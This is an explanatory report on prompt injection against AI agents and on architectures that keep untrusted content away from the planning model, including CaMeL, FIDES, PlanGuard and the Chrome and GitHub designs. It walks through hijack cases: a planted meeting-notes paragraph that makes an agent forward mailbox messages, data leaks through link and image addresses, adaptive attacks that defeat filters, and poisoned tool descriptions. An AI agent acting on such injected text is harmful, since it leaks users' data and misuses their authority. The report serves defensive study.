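# Does separating untrusted reading from privileged action contain prompt injection?

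## Injected instructions and the idea of separating reader from actor

Prompt injection is an attack that gets a language model to follow instructions in text it should only have read. It matters most for AI agents, which are language models connected to email, files, web browsers or bank accounts so that they can act on a person's behalf. An agent spends much of its time reading what security researchers call untrusted content, which is anything an attacker may have written, such as an email, a web page or a shared file. One family of defences splits the agent into a part that reads untrusted content but cannot act, and a part that acts but never reads untrusted content. This is a drastic change to an assistant, and the case for it rests on how agents work and how badly milder defences have performed.

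### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by giving it tools, which are functions it can call to read data or act, and writing ordinary software around it. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes the usual arrangement. The developer prompts the model to write any tool request in a fixed format. Software scans the model's output for that format, runs the function, and puts the result into the next prompt. The model reads everything so far and writes either another tool request or a final answer.

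Suppose a user tells an assistant, "Find Bob's address in the latest meeting notes and send him the document they mention." The first tool call returns the notes as text, and the model picks out an address and the name of a document. A second call fetches the document and a third emails it. The user never said what Bob's address was or which document to send. Both come from the notes, so the assistant cannot do the job unless the notes' contents affect what it does.

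By the second step, the model's input is a single text containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and the notes. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that language models have no formal way to tell instructions from data. A developer can mark where the notes begin and end, and training can make a model less likely to act on text between the marks. But the marks are also text, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in the notes.

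Now suppose that someone from outside the company attended the meeting and can edit the notes. He adds a paragraph, disguised as company procedure, that requires the assistant to find certain messages in the user's mailbox and forward them to a records address before sharing a document. The address is his own. The model reads this paragraph in the same stream as the user's request and may well write a call to search the mailbox. The software runs the call because it is a well-formed request for a tool that the agent is allowed to use. Another call forwards the messages. The model then sends Bob the document and reports that it has finished. No component has malfunctioned, and the user may notice nothing because Bob did get the document.

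### Harms and threat model

The attack on the notes misused the agent's authority and stole private data. Willison compares the misuse to the "confused deputy" of computer security, a program that another program tricks into misusing its privileges. The two kinds of damage often occur together, but an injected instruction can make the agent delete the user's email without any data being stolen. Willison also shows that data can leave without any conspicuous action. The model can write private text into the address of a link and invite the user to click, or into the address of an image, in which case the data leaves as soon as the user's screen displays the answer.

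The attacker in this setting writes some of what the agent reads and sees some of what it sends, such as emails to his inbox or requests to his server. He does not write the user's request or control the model or the software around it. It is prudent to assume that he knows how the agent works, but he needn't know much about his victims. In the September 2026 system card (test report) for its model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic notes that if the attack works, one email sent to a thousand inboxes compromises every agent that summarises it.

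Treating the user's request as separate from untrusted text is partly a simplification. Willison concedes that a user who pastes an attacker's text into the request defeats his proposed defence. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "prompt injection" more broadly and counts malicious users among the attackers too.

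### What AgentDojo measures

Much of the evidence about defences comes from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues built. It simulates four environments: a bank, a travel agency, a Slack chat, and an office workspace with email, calendar and files. Each has working tools and a state that the tools change. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same environment gives 629 security cases (the workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, so it contributes 240). *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the count at over 900.

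In each case, the attacker's text sits somewhere an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as the body of an email. In one Slack task, the agent must invite a woman named Dora, whose email address is on her website. As in the request about Bob, the agent has to take a recipient from a page it has no reason to trust.

After each run, ordinary code inspects the environment and the agent's answer to see whether the user's task got done and whether the attacker's did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided a language model as judge because an injection good enough to hijack the agent might hijack the judge as well. They report three numbers:

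- benign utility, the share of user tasks solved when nobody is attacking;
- utility under attack, the share of security cases in which the agent solves the user's task without any harmful side effect;
- targeted attack success rate, the share of cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

The first two keep the third honest, since an agent that refuses to do anything has a perfect security record.

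The third number also depends entirely on the attack used. Debenedetti and colleagues expected this and designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks aimed at particular defences. Many later evaluations of defences have run only fixed attacks.

### Why filters and training are not guarantees

The obvious remedies still let the same agent read untrusted text and take privileged actions. A developer can word the prompt more carefully, train the model to ignore injected instructions, or filter the input with a second model. The developer can also require the user to approve every sensitive action, but Willison expects that users would soon click "OK" on everything, and an assistant that needs constant approval saves little work.

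Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call the prompting, training and filtering methods heuristic, meaning that they make attacks harder but don't rule any out. They point to computer vision, where researchers have worked for more than a decade on images altered to fool a classifier and still haven't solved the problem.

The strongest evidence on this comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and used a lot of computing power. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed texts, scored how well they worked on the defended model, and kept and revised the better ones. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve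 defences.

Some of the drops are startling because the benchmark stayed the same. Two of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting puts special markers around text to tell the model what to attend to, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted content. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Some successful attacks presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, as the paragraph in the meeting notes does. Repeating the user's request does little against this, because the malicious task appears to serve that request.

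Filters did little better. Three of the four detectors let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. A cleverer scheme called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The search reached a 76% success rate without information about the second run. When given the details, it produced texts that told the model to ignore the malicious instruction if it was only summarising, and the rate rose to 95%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 human participants, who succeeded in every case tested.

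The study has limits. The attackers had generous budgets and, in the detector tests, could see the detector's confidence scores. Two of the twelve defences were built mainly against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. The study is a good reason to look for another kind of defence, but it is not evidence that separating the reading of untrusted content from the power to act works, because none of the twelve defences does this.

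Models have become much harder to fool since then, at least with attacks that were not made for them. The security firm Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of attacks drawn from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the first of these competitions. In the September 2026 results that Anthropic published, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Claude Opus 5. The rate was 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% against most of the others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, from July, reports rates of 2.0% for Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol on a smaller set of attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it includes.

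A single attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time. If the benchmark were a fair guide to real attacks, which is far from certain, the sender of the email to a thousand inboxes could expect about one success.

Gray Swan also trains an automated attacker called Shade, which tailors its attacks to the target and gets 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan built a stronger version in 2026. Anthropic reports the share of tries that succeeded against each model with extended reasoning switched on. The last column shows the results with probes, a filter that inspects tool results before the model acts on them.

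| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Anthropic regards this as a stress test, since the attacker trained on the same 40 scenarios and real attackers rarely get that chance. The Fable 5.1 figure also includes answers from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which takes over when a separate safety filter flags a request as a possible cyberattack. Every successful attack on Fable 5.1 came through those answers. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, though these may have been easier cases because the filter had already diverted the requests it flagged. Even so, Opus 5 had looked nearly safe until it faced a better-trained attacker, against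 which it failed on nine tries in ten. The probes cut the rate by a lot, but the attacker still got through at least once in each of the 40 scenarios.

The filters' best result comes from web browsing. In July, with probes and a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of 129 test environments. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated this as a possible solution, but noted that OpenAI had admitted the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. By Anthropic's September account, the attacks in its browser test came from testing the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the result is weak evidence about what an attacker working on the newer system could find.

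### Willison's proposal

Willison, a programmer who writes a widely read blog on language models, published his alternative on April 25, 2023. He assumed that nobody would fix the model soon and asked what people could safely build anyway. He began with the rule that a model reading untrusted content must not be able to take actions an attacker could abuse. If the model might also see private data, it must have no way to send that data out, including through links and images. He admitted that this seemed to rule out most of what people want from an assistant.

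His workaround was to use two models. The privileged model has the tools and never receives untrusted content, while the quarantined model reads that content and has no tools. Ordinary software carries values between them.

Near the end of the post he calls the solution "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and worse to use. A single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model wastes all the effort. Text from the quarantined model can also still persuade the user to give data away. In April 2025 he added a note that a paper from Google DeepMind had identified a potential flaw in the design and proposed a more developed system, CaMeL, to address it.

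The idea has held up better than his verdict might suggest. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make it the common principle of six designs, which require that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful consequences. No filter can guarantee this, and whether separating the reader from the actor can do so depends on what the attacker wants.

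In the hijacked run of the Bob example, the agent searched the mailbox, which nobody had asked it to do. A split could prevent that by limiting the agent to reading the notes, fetching one document and sending one email. The attacker can still replace Bob's address in the notes with his own, so that he receives the email the user asked for. He can instead have the notes link to a document on his own server. The agent's request for the document then reaches him, and if the agent fetches it only when some private fact is true, he learns that fact from the request.

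Any such design raises three separate questions: can the attacker add an action, can he corrupt one already planned, and can he learn a secret?

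## Designs that keep untrusted content away from the planner

Most designs that separate reading from acting use the three components of Willison's proposal. The planner is the privileged model, which decides on the tool calls. The quarantined model can only return answers. The controller is the ordinary software between them, which runs the plan, stores values and makes the tool calls. The designs differ in how early the planner must fix its plan and in how much information it receives afterwards.

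Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns, two of which are little help with the request about Bob. In the action-selector pattern, a model matches the request to one of a few ready-made actions and never sees what the action returns. A customer service chatbot, for example, might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or point to the page for changing a password. Because no tool output reaches the model, an injection in that output can't affect it, but the model also can't get Bob's address out of the notes.

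The context-minimisation pattern guards against malicious instructions in the user's own prompt. Suppose a customer asks a chatbot for a quote on a car and includes an instruction to offer a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query and then deletes the request, so the model doesn't see the instruction when it writes its reply. In Bob's case the request is honest and the attack is in the notes, so this pattern doesn't address it.

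The other four patterns can all handle at least part of the request.

### Plan-then-execute

Here the model writes down its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. For Bob, the list has three entries:

1. read the latest meeting notes;
2. fetch the document called ____;
3. email that document to ____.

The controller makes the first call and gives the notes to the model, which fills in the blanks. The model does read the attacker's paragraph, but the controller blocks any call that isn't on the list. If the model follows the paragraph's instructions and requests a mailbox search, the search doesn't run.

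How much protection a fixed plan gives depends on which values it leaves to be filled in from untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then email the boss, whose address is already specified. An injection in a calendar entry can rewrite the body of the email but can't redirect it. In the request about Bob, the user gave no address, so the plan leaves the recipient blank as well as the document, and the model that fills in both has just read the attacker's text. The attacker can no longer access the mailbox, but he can choose which document is sent and have it sent to himself.

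### The dual-model pattern

Willison's design keeps the notes away from the planner altogether. The planner works with names such as $VAR1, and only the controller knows what they stand for. The request about Bob would go like this:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest meeting notes, to be stored as $VAR1. The controller fetches the notes, stores them and reports only that it has done so.
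3. The planner asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the text of the notes, runs the quarantined model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
4. The planner asks for the name of the document in the same way, and the controller stores it as $VAR3.
5. The planner asks for the document called $VAR3. The controller looks up the name, fetches the document and stores it as $VAR4.
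6. The planner asks to email $VAR4 to $VAR2. The controller fills in both values and sends the email.
7. The planner writes a reply along the lines of "I sent $VAR3 to $VAR2", and the controller fills in the names before showing it to the user.

The attacker's paragraph reaches only the quarantined model, in steps 3 and 4. If that model follows the instructions in it and writes a request to search the mailbox, the request is just stored as text in $VAR2, where an email address should be. The text is useless as an address, and the planner receives no sign that anything unusual has happened.

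A more limited attack works better. If the attacker's text makes the quarantined model return an address he controls as Bob's, the controller sends him the document in step 6, even though the planner has made the right calls in the right order. A careful user could notice the wrong address in the reply, but only after the email has been sent. Google DeepMind's researchers found this flaw, and Willison (2025) says in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that it was new to him.

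Unlike plan-then-execute, the dual-model pattern lets the planner decide on each step as it goes, since the planner normally sees no text from the notes that could influence the decision. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the answer is exactly one of them and pass it to the planner. The assistant could use this to find out whether the notes mention a document and, if they don't, ask the user. The exception would also give whoever wrote the notes some influence over what the planner does next.

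### Map-reduce

Map-reduce is a special case of the dual-model pattern for jobs that involve many documents. It is named after a distributed computing method in which many machines each process one piece of the data and a final step combines the results.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. The controller starts a separate reader for each file, which reports only whether that file contains an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file marked as an invoice, but could have achieved the same by planting a real one. The malicious file can't change the verdict on any other file because its reader never sees another file.

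Either ordinary code or a model with tools can combine the answers. The code must use an operation that still works if somebody has tampered with a few of them. If a model does it, the controller must first check that every answer has a harmless form, such as a number. In the invoice example, a model writes the final email, and it must attach the files without reading them. Otherwise, an instruction in a file marked as an invoice will reach it.

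For Bob, the pattern could help to find the right notes. A separate reader for each file in the shared folder would report whether that file records the latest meeting. The attacker's file could make its own reader wrongly answer yes, but it couldn't change the answer for the real notes. Once the controller has chosen one set of notes, the address comes from that file alone, so extracting it is as risky as in the dual-model pattern. If the address also appeared in the meeting invitation and in Bob's last email, three readers could each extract it from a different source, and the controller could accept an address that at least two of them returned. The attacker would then have to tamper with two sources.

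### Code-then-execute and CaMeL

The planner in the dual-model pattern issues one command at a time. In code-then-execute, it writes a complete program before anything runs. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's CaMeL. For Bob, the planner would write something like this:

```
notes    = latest_meeting_notes()
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Bob's address?", notes, EmailAddress)
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob want?", notes, Text)
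document = fetch_document(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The language is a restricted version of Python, which the researchers chose because models already write Python well. CaMeL's controller is a custom interpreter that breaks the program into its grammatical parts, evaluates them one by one and makes the tool calls itself. The quarantined model behaves like any other function, taking text and a question and returning a value of the requested type. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can only alter the value that the interpreter stores in a variable.

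So far this is no safer for Bob than the dual-model pattern, since the address may still be the attacker's. But the interpreter evaluates every step and labels each value as it goes. The label on `address` records that it came from `notes` and that outsiders can edit the notes. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the recipient's label against a policy. With a suitable policy, it would stop and require the user's approval for an unrecognised address.

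Writing the program first also makes it possible to inspect every branch and loop the agent could follow before the agent touches any untrusted content. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension, CaMeLoT, that translates the program into a diagram of possible states and checks it against rules before any tool runs. One of their rules forbids sending a direct message to an untrusted recipient. Under an equivalent rule for email, CaMeLoT would reject the program for Bob, because it ranks answers from the quarantined model as the least trustworthy kind of value. It would then send the planner a description of the problem and request a repaired plan.

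The drawback is that the planner has to write the program without seeing the untrusted content. If the notes refer to the document as "the thing from last week", the program will search for a title that doesn't exist, unless the planner anticipated the problem and wrote a branch for it.

Willison also points out a privacy benefit. Pulling an address out of some notes is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer could serve as the quarantined model. The company that hosts the planner would then see the request but none of the user's files.

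### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, which goes back to choosing one step at a time. The team observed that hiding every tool result from the planner is wasteful, because many results are harmless and the planner makes better decisions when it can see them. FIDES therefore hides only the results that would taint the planner's context (everything it has read so far during the task).

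Each piece of data carries a label with two parts, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may see it. In the simplest version, trusted ranks below untrusted and public ranks below secret. The context has a label too, and it starts out as trusted and public. The algorithm, in short form, runs as follows:

```
When the user's request arrives:
    add it to the history; ask the model for the next step

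When a tool returns a value v:
    if v's label is not at or below the context's label:
        store v under a new name x; add only x to the history
    otherwise:
        add v to the history, treating each field inside v the same way
    ask the model for the next step

When the model requests a tool call:
    replace variable names in the arguments with stored values and labels
    check the policy; make the call, or stop

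When the model gives a final answer:
    return it
```

Costa and colleagues also describe a simpler planner that stores every tool result in a variable. FIDES adds the comparison of labels, which applies to both secrets and untrusted text. It therefore also stores a confidential document from a trusted colleague in a variable while the context is still public.

Suppose the tool that reads meeting notes returns a record with two fields, a date and the text. The date comes from the company's own calendar and is trusted and public, while outsiders can edit the text. The planner receives the date and a variable name in place of the text. If the date is three months old, the planner can search for more recent notes, which the dual-model planner couldn't do without querying the quarantined model. Otherwise it works much as in the dual-model pattern. Its `query_llm` tool queries a quarantined model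 about a variable and stores the answer in a new variable. The planner can require the answer to have a particular form.

Costa and colleagues illustrate the limits with tasks for an office assistant. To send the user's top three emails to a colleague on Slack, the planner can pass them along by name without any model reading them. To send a summary instead, it needs `query_llm`. In both cases, as with the request about Bob, the planner can make the same calls whatever the emails contain. They contrast this with a request to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, where the tools the assistant needs depend on what is on the list, so no single plan could be right for every list.

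For such cases FIDES has a tool called `inspect`, which copies the contents of a variable into the planner's context. The planner can then read the to-do list, along with anything an attacker has written in it. The context is now untrusted, and the policy can block any consequential action the planner proposes. The planner is therefore isolated only until it uses `inspect`. After that, FIDES is an ordinary exposed agent whose tool calls must pass the policy.

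The policy matters even when the planner never reads the untrusted content. Costa and colleagues suggest a rule for sending messages under which the text may depend on untrusted content but the decision to send and the recipient may not. Under that rule, FIDES would carry out the plan for Bob up to the last step and then refuse to send the email.

### The designs compared

The controller handles the real values in every design. It is ordinary code, so an instruction hidden in a value means nothing to it. What matters is which text the models see:

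| Design | What the model choosing actions sees | What a separate reader sees | When the choice of calls is final | What untrusted content can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The request | No reader | As soon as the model picks an action | The results shown to the user |
| Context-minimisation | The request, then only the query results | No reader | Once the request has become a query | The reply, if an attacker can write to the database |
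| Plan-then-execute | The request, then the tool results | No reader | Before the first call | Every argument the plan leaves blank |
| Dual-model | The request, variable names and checked category answers | The text the planner asks about | One step at a time | Stored values, and the next step if the planner gets a category answer |
| Map-reduce | The request and restricted answers | One document per reader | Before the readers start, if code combines the answers | Each document's own answer |
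| Code-then-execute (CaMeL) | The request | The text the program passes on | Before the first call | Stored values, and which branch the program takes |
| FIDES | The request, harmless results and variable names, plus raw text after `inspect` | The variables the planner asks about | One step at a time | Stored values, and later calls after `inspect` |

Plan-then-execute limits what the model can do but not what it reads, so the model that fills in the arguments is exposed to untrusted content. In the dual-model pattern and CaMeL, the planner doesn't see that content, but the attacker can still change Bob's address through the quarantined model. Without a policy, this attacker can do roughly the same thing under all three designs.

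### Summaries from sub-agents

Many agents hand reading jobs, such as looking at a web page, to a sub-agent. The sub-agent reads the page in its own context and returns a summary to the main model. This closely resembles the dual-model pattern, and the sub-agent may well have no tools, but the main model still reads free text written by a model that has read the attacker's text.

Willison warned against this in 2023 when he discussed chaining, which feeds one model's output into another. A well-crafted injection can get the first model to repeat it, or a version of it, in its output. In Bob's case, the summary might include a claim that company procedure requires the assistant to forward certain messages before sharing the document. The main model would read this just before choosing its next action, and it has the tools to carry out the instruction. Summarising may garble some attacks, so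 the sub-agent could still be a useful filter. But it isn't a split, because only the two models' behaviour prevents the instruction from getting through.

Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, lists a separate context window for fetched web pages as one of its safeguards. This keeps the raw page away from the main model, but instructions in the page may still reach it, depending on the form in which results are passed back.

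### Checking an exposed agent against a clean plan

PlanGuard, a defence by Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, does have an isolated planner, but that planner never acts. An ordinary agent reads everything and proposes tool calls. Separately, the isolated planner sees only the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and lists the calls it would expect. Software then compares each proposed call with the list:

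- if the tool and its arguments match an entry exactly, the call goes through;
- if the tool isn't on the list, the software blocks the call;
- if the tool is on the list but the arguments differ, another model decides whether the difference is harmless.

Gong and Deng tested this on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 cases covering 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals. To make the test hard, they told the agent to obey any command it found in a tool's output. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time without the defence and never with it. The rules alone also stopped every attack, but they blocked legitimate calls in 27% of harmless cases in one half of the benchmark and 38% in the other, often over trivial differences such as "last_week" written without the underscore. Adding the extra model cut the overall false alarm rate to 1.49%.

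The zero is less impressive than it looks because the attackers' goals in this benchmark seem to call mostly for tools that the user's task doesn't need, and the rules catch those by name. Bob's case is harder because the isolated planner can predict an email but not its address. Every address is therefore a mismatch, including the right one, and the decision falls to the extra model. That model isn't shown the notes, but it is shown the exposed agent's stated reasons for the call, which the attacker may have shaped. The list also doesn't specify the order or number of calls, so an agent can repeat an expected call ten times and pass the check each time.

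Still, an agent with a checker can read any content and change its approach as it learns more, and a developer can add the checker without redesigning the agent.

### Google Chrome

The agent in Google's Chrome browser uses an isolated model to check the actions that another model plans. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that the planning model reads web pages and is therefore inherently vulnerable to prompt injection. The checking model, called the User Alignment Critic, sees only metadata about each proposed action and no unfiltered web content. It vetoes actions that don't serve the user's goal and gives the planning model feedback so that it can try again. Parker says that the dual-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired the design, but unlike them, it exposes the planner to untrusted content.

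The Critic should be harder to manipulate than PlanGuard's extra model if the metadata really leaves out the planning model's reasoning, which the attacker can influence. It would probably veto a mailbox search that the user never asked for. But like PlanGuard's planner, it doesn't have Bob's address, so it could approve an email that sends the right document to the wrong person.

Google adds other limits that don't depend on the Critic. Another function that never sees untrusted web content decides which websites are relevant to the task. The full design has one set of sites the agent may read and another where it may also click and type, although Google began with a simpler version that tracks only the second set. To guard against leaks through links, ordinary code allows web addresses generated by the model only if they are known public ones. Chrome also tries to get the user's permission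 before the agent sends a message or makes a purchase, which would give the user a chance to notice the wrong address.

The arrangement was still in place in August 2026. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) describes the Critic as part of Chrome's "auto browse" feature and confirms that it analyses only an action's metadata.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows run AI agents on software repositories to do jobs such as fixing documentation or proposing tests. The agents read bug reports and comments that anyone may have written. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a design that treats the agent as untrusted from the start and separates it from the power to change anything. The agent can read the repository but has no write access, passwords or keys. To open an issue or propose a code change, it adds a request to a buffer. After the agent exits, other software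 checks the requests and carries out the ones that pass.

The developer of a workflow decides which kinds of change to allow and how many, such as at most three proposed code changes per run. The software also removes secrets and unwanted links from the text. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes one more stage, in which an AI model checks the buffered requests for leaked secrets and malicious code and can stop the whole workflow. This model has no write access either, but it reads text from an agent that an attacker may control, so the attacker may be able to fool it, as with other filters.

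The planner is therefore fully exposed to untrusted content. If the assistant that handles Bob's request worked this way, the hijacked model would put an email to the attacker in the buffer, and the controller would find one email of a permitted kind with no secrets in it. The design limits the damage to the kinds of change the developer has allowed, but these can be serious. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* notes that some configurations publish content or merge code changes automatically.

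### Microsoft Agent Framework

Of these three companies, only Microsoft offers a planner that doesn't read untrusted content. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents in Python. When a tool returns content labeled untrusted, the framework stores it and gives the main model only a variable name. The main model can query a quarantined model, which has no tools, about the content. This is the default, but developers can turn it off.

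Microsoft's walkthrough turns hiding off to show what the policies do by themselves. An agent that sorts bug reports reads one with a hidden instruction to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. The main model sees the instruction and may open the file. The framework labels the contents private and then blocks the comment, because private data may not be posted publicly. With hiding on, the main model would not have read the instruction.

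Even then, the main model can use a tool to read a stored variable directly, though the framework logs this. The isolation also depends on how tool output is labelled. In the May announcement, Microsoft says the framework treats tool output as trusted if the developer forgot to label it, so the main model would read it in full. Microsoft's documentation says instead that unlabelled output is untrusted by default, which is safer.

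The documentation is less clear about what happens to the quarantined model's answers. It describes a summary as returned to the store with an untrusted label, but also as something the main model can reason over. If the main model receives only a variable name for the summary, this is the dual-model pattern. If it reads the summary itself, the design is closer to a sub-agent that reports in free text, although the policies would still apply to the main model's later actions.

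Microsoft's *Information-flow control* also describes an experimental option in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. The option keeps one label for the agent's whole context, updates that label after every tool result and checks certain tool calls against it. Microsoft describes tracking labels in this option but not hiding content, so it appears to apply a policy check to a planner that still reads untrusted content.

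The Agent Framework had a different security problem in November 2026, when someone uploaded two unauthorised versions of its Python package that contained code to steal credentials. Microsoft had them removed and took the project's code repository offline. On November 25, Microsoft had no confirmed date for restoring access.

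## The guarantee that no new action can be added, and when it fails

In the Bob example, the hijacked assistant searched the user's mailbox. Nothing should prompt a planner that never sees the meeting notes to add that search. Researchers use the term control-flow integrity for the guarantee that untrusted text cannot add new actions. The term comes from systems security, where it means that a running program can follow only the paths that a policy permits.

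*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines control-flow integrity for agents in terms of a control-flow plan. This plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the values the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it can do only what such a plan allows, and if the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

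The attacker can still choose among the plan's branches. Suppose the plan is to send Bob the document if the notes name one and otherwise to ask the user. Whoever writes the notes decides which happens but can't make the agent do anything else. The guarantee also doesn't cover the values that go into the calls, such as Bob's address. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) treats the protection of those values as a separate property, data-flow security.

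### The argument for the guarantee

The case for control-flow integrity rests on four premises:

1. The planner reads only trusted text.
2. Untrusted content cannot change the plan once the agent has read it.
3. Only the controller calls tools, and it follows the plan.
4. No step of the plan treats content as instructions.

Suppose the agent makes a tool call. By the third premise, the controller made the call because the plan contains it. By the first two, the planner wrote the plan from trusted text, and nothing in the notes has changed it since. So the planner included the call without any influence from the attacker. The fourth premise rules out plans with a step like "follow any instructions in the notes". Such a plan would satisfy the other three premises but still let the attacker choose the action.

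The argument does not depend on how well a model resists injections. Even if the quarantined model obeys every malicious instruction it reads, it can only return a bad value. This is why Foerster and colleagues call attacks that add actions structurally impossible in the dual-model pattern. Even an attacker with the computing resources that Nasr and colleagues had could not add an action by trying more texts.

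In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) includes most of the guarantee's premises as assumptions in a formal model of an agent. In the model, a trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, a trusted interpreter runs it, and a monitor checks every call. The model doesn't cover poisoned tools, multi-agent systems or mistakes by the planner, and attackers have got in through all three.

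### Text that reaches the planner

If the planner reads hostile text, an attacker can change the whole plan. *PlanFlip* (Wang, 2026) tested this on systems in which one copy of a model plans, a second carries out the steps and a third, the critic, checks the result. The attacker added one entry to the planner's context, disguised as a tool result or a retrieved document. Depending on the attack, the entry replaced the goal, reordered the priorities, supplied false facts or redefined the planner's role. Wang ran nine models through 3,479 episodes and counted an attack as successful when the critic judged that the result had drifted from the goal or was unsafe. GPT-5 did worst, with attacks succeeding 68% of the time overall and 90% of the time when the entry replaced the goal.

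The measure understates the problem for some models, because it depends on a critic that shares the planner's weaknesses. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the critic almost never flagged a problem, although the attacked plans differed from the clean ones by 45% to 77%. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs, but two other models, used as judges, both rated the plans as having moved away from the goal. DeepSeek-R1's plans didn't change under any of the attacks. The other results justify checking every route by which text enters the planner's prompt.

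**Tool descriptions** are one such route. A planner can't choose tools without knowing what they do, so its prompt includes a description of each. Many agents now get their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets a server offer tools to any agent that connects, and the outside suppliers of those tools write the descriptions.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to move money between two accounts. An attacker has added a note to the description of an available tool that backs up account information, claiming that the agent must email the account details to a certain address before any transfer. The planner treats this as a rule and adds the email to its plan. It never calls the backup tool, so inspecting the tools the agent used would reveal nothing suspicious. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark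 for these attacks, also counts a malicious description as successful when the malicious step becomes part of the plan.

Shi and colleagues tested the attack on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the planner. They poisoned about 40% of the tools in each environment, choosing ones that agents rarely use, and targeted sensitive tools such as the one that sends money. The attack succeeded at a high rate against the five defences they tested. Users would have had trouble noticing it because the agents still completed most of their tasks. For DRIFT and Progent, two defences that generate and enforce a security policy for each task, the team wrote tool descriptions that also misled the policy generator.

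CaMeL's planner also reads tool descriptions before it writes a program, though CaMeL was not one of the five. If a description leads the planner to add an email, the controller will send it like any other. Peters-Gill and colleagues count tool descriptions as trusted information, so by their definition the agent would still have control-flow integrity.

Shi and colleagues propose a fix called Tool-Guard. Before each tool call, it checks whether the call serves the user's request and whether its arguments come from the request or from earlier results. If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard moves that tool to a separate list and runs the planner again, once with each list, so that tool descriptions on one list can't influence the use of tools on the other. Tool-Guard reduced the attack success rate to almost zero but increased the amount of text processed by about 50%. An injected call that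 passes both checks still runs, so Tool-Guard is a better filter but doesn't restore the guarantee that no new action can be added.

Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, tried removing the descriptions. In one mode of their system, based on an earlier design called ACE, a model reads only the user's request and invents the tools that the task seems to need. The planner writes its plan with these imaginary tools before the system looks for installed tools that match. This keeps a supplier's text away from the planner, but about three quarters of the runs failed because the system couldn't find a match. The share of AgentDojo tasks completed fell from 53.0% to 14.1%, and to zero in the travel environment. Girrens and Wang used a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, so a stronger one might do better. For now, a developer is better off writing or reviewing every description and not letting suppliers change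 it afterwards.

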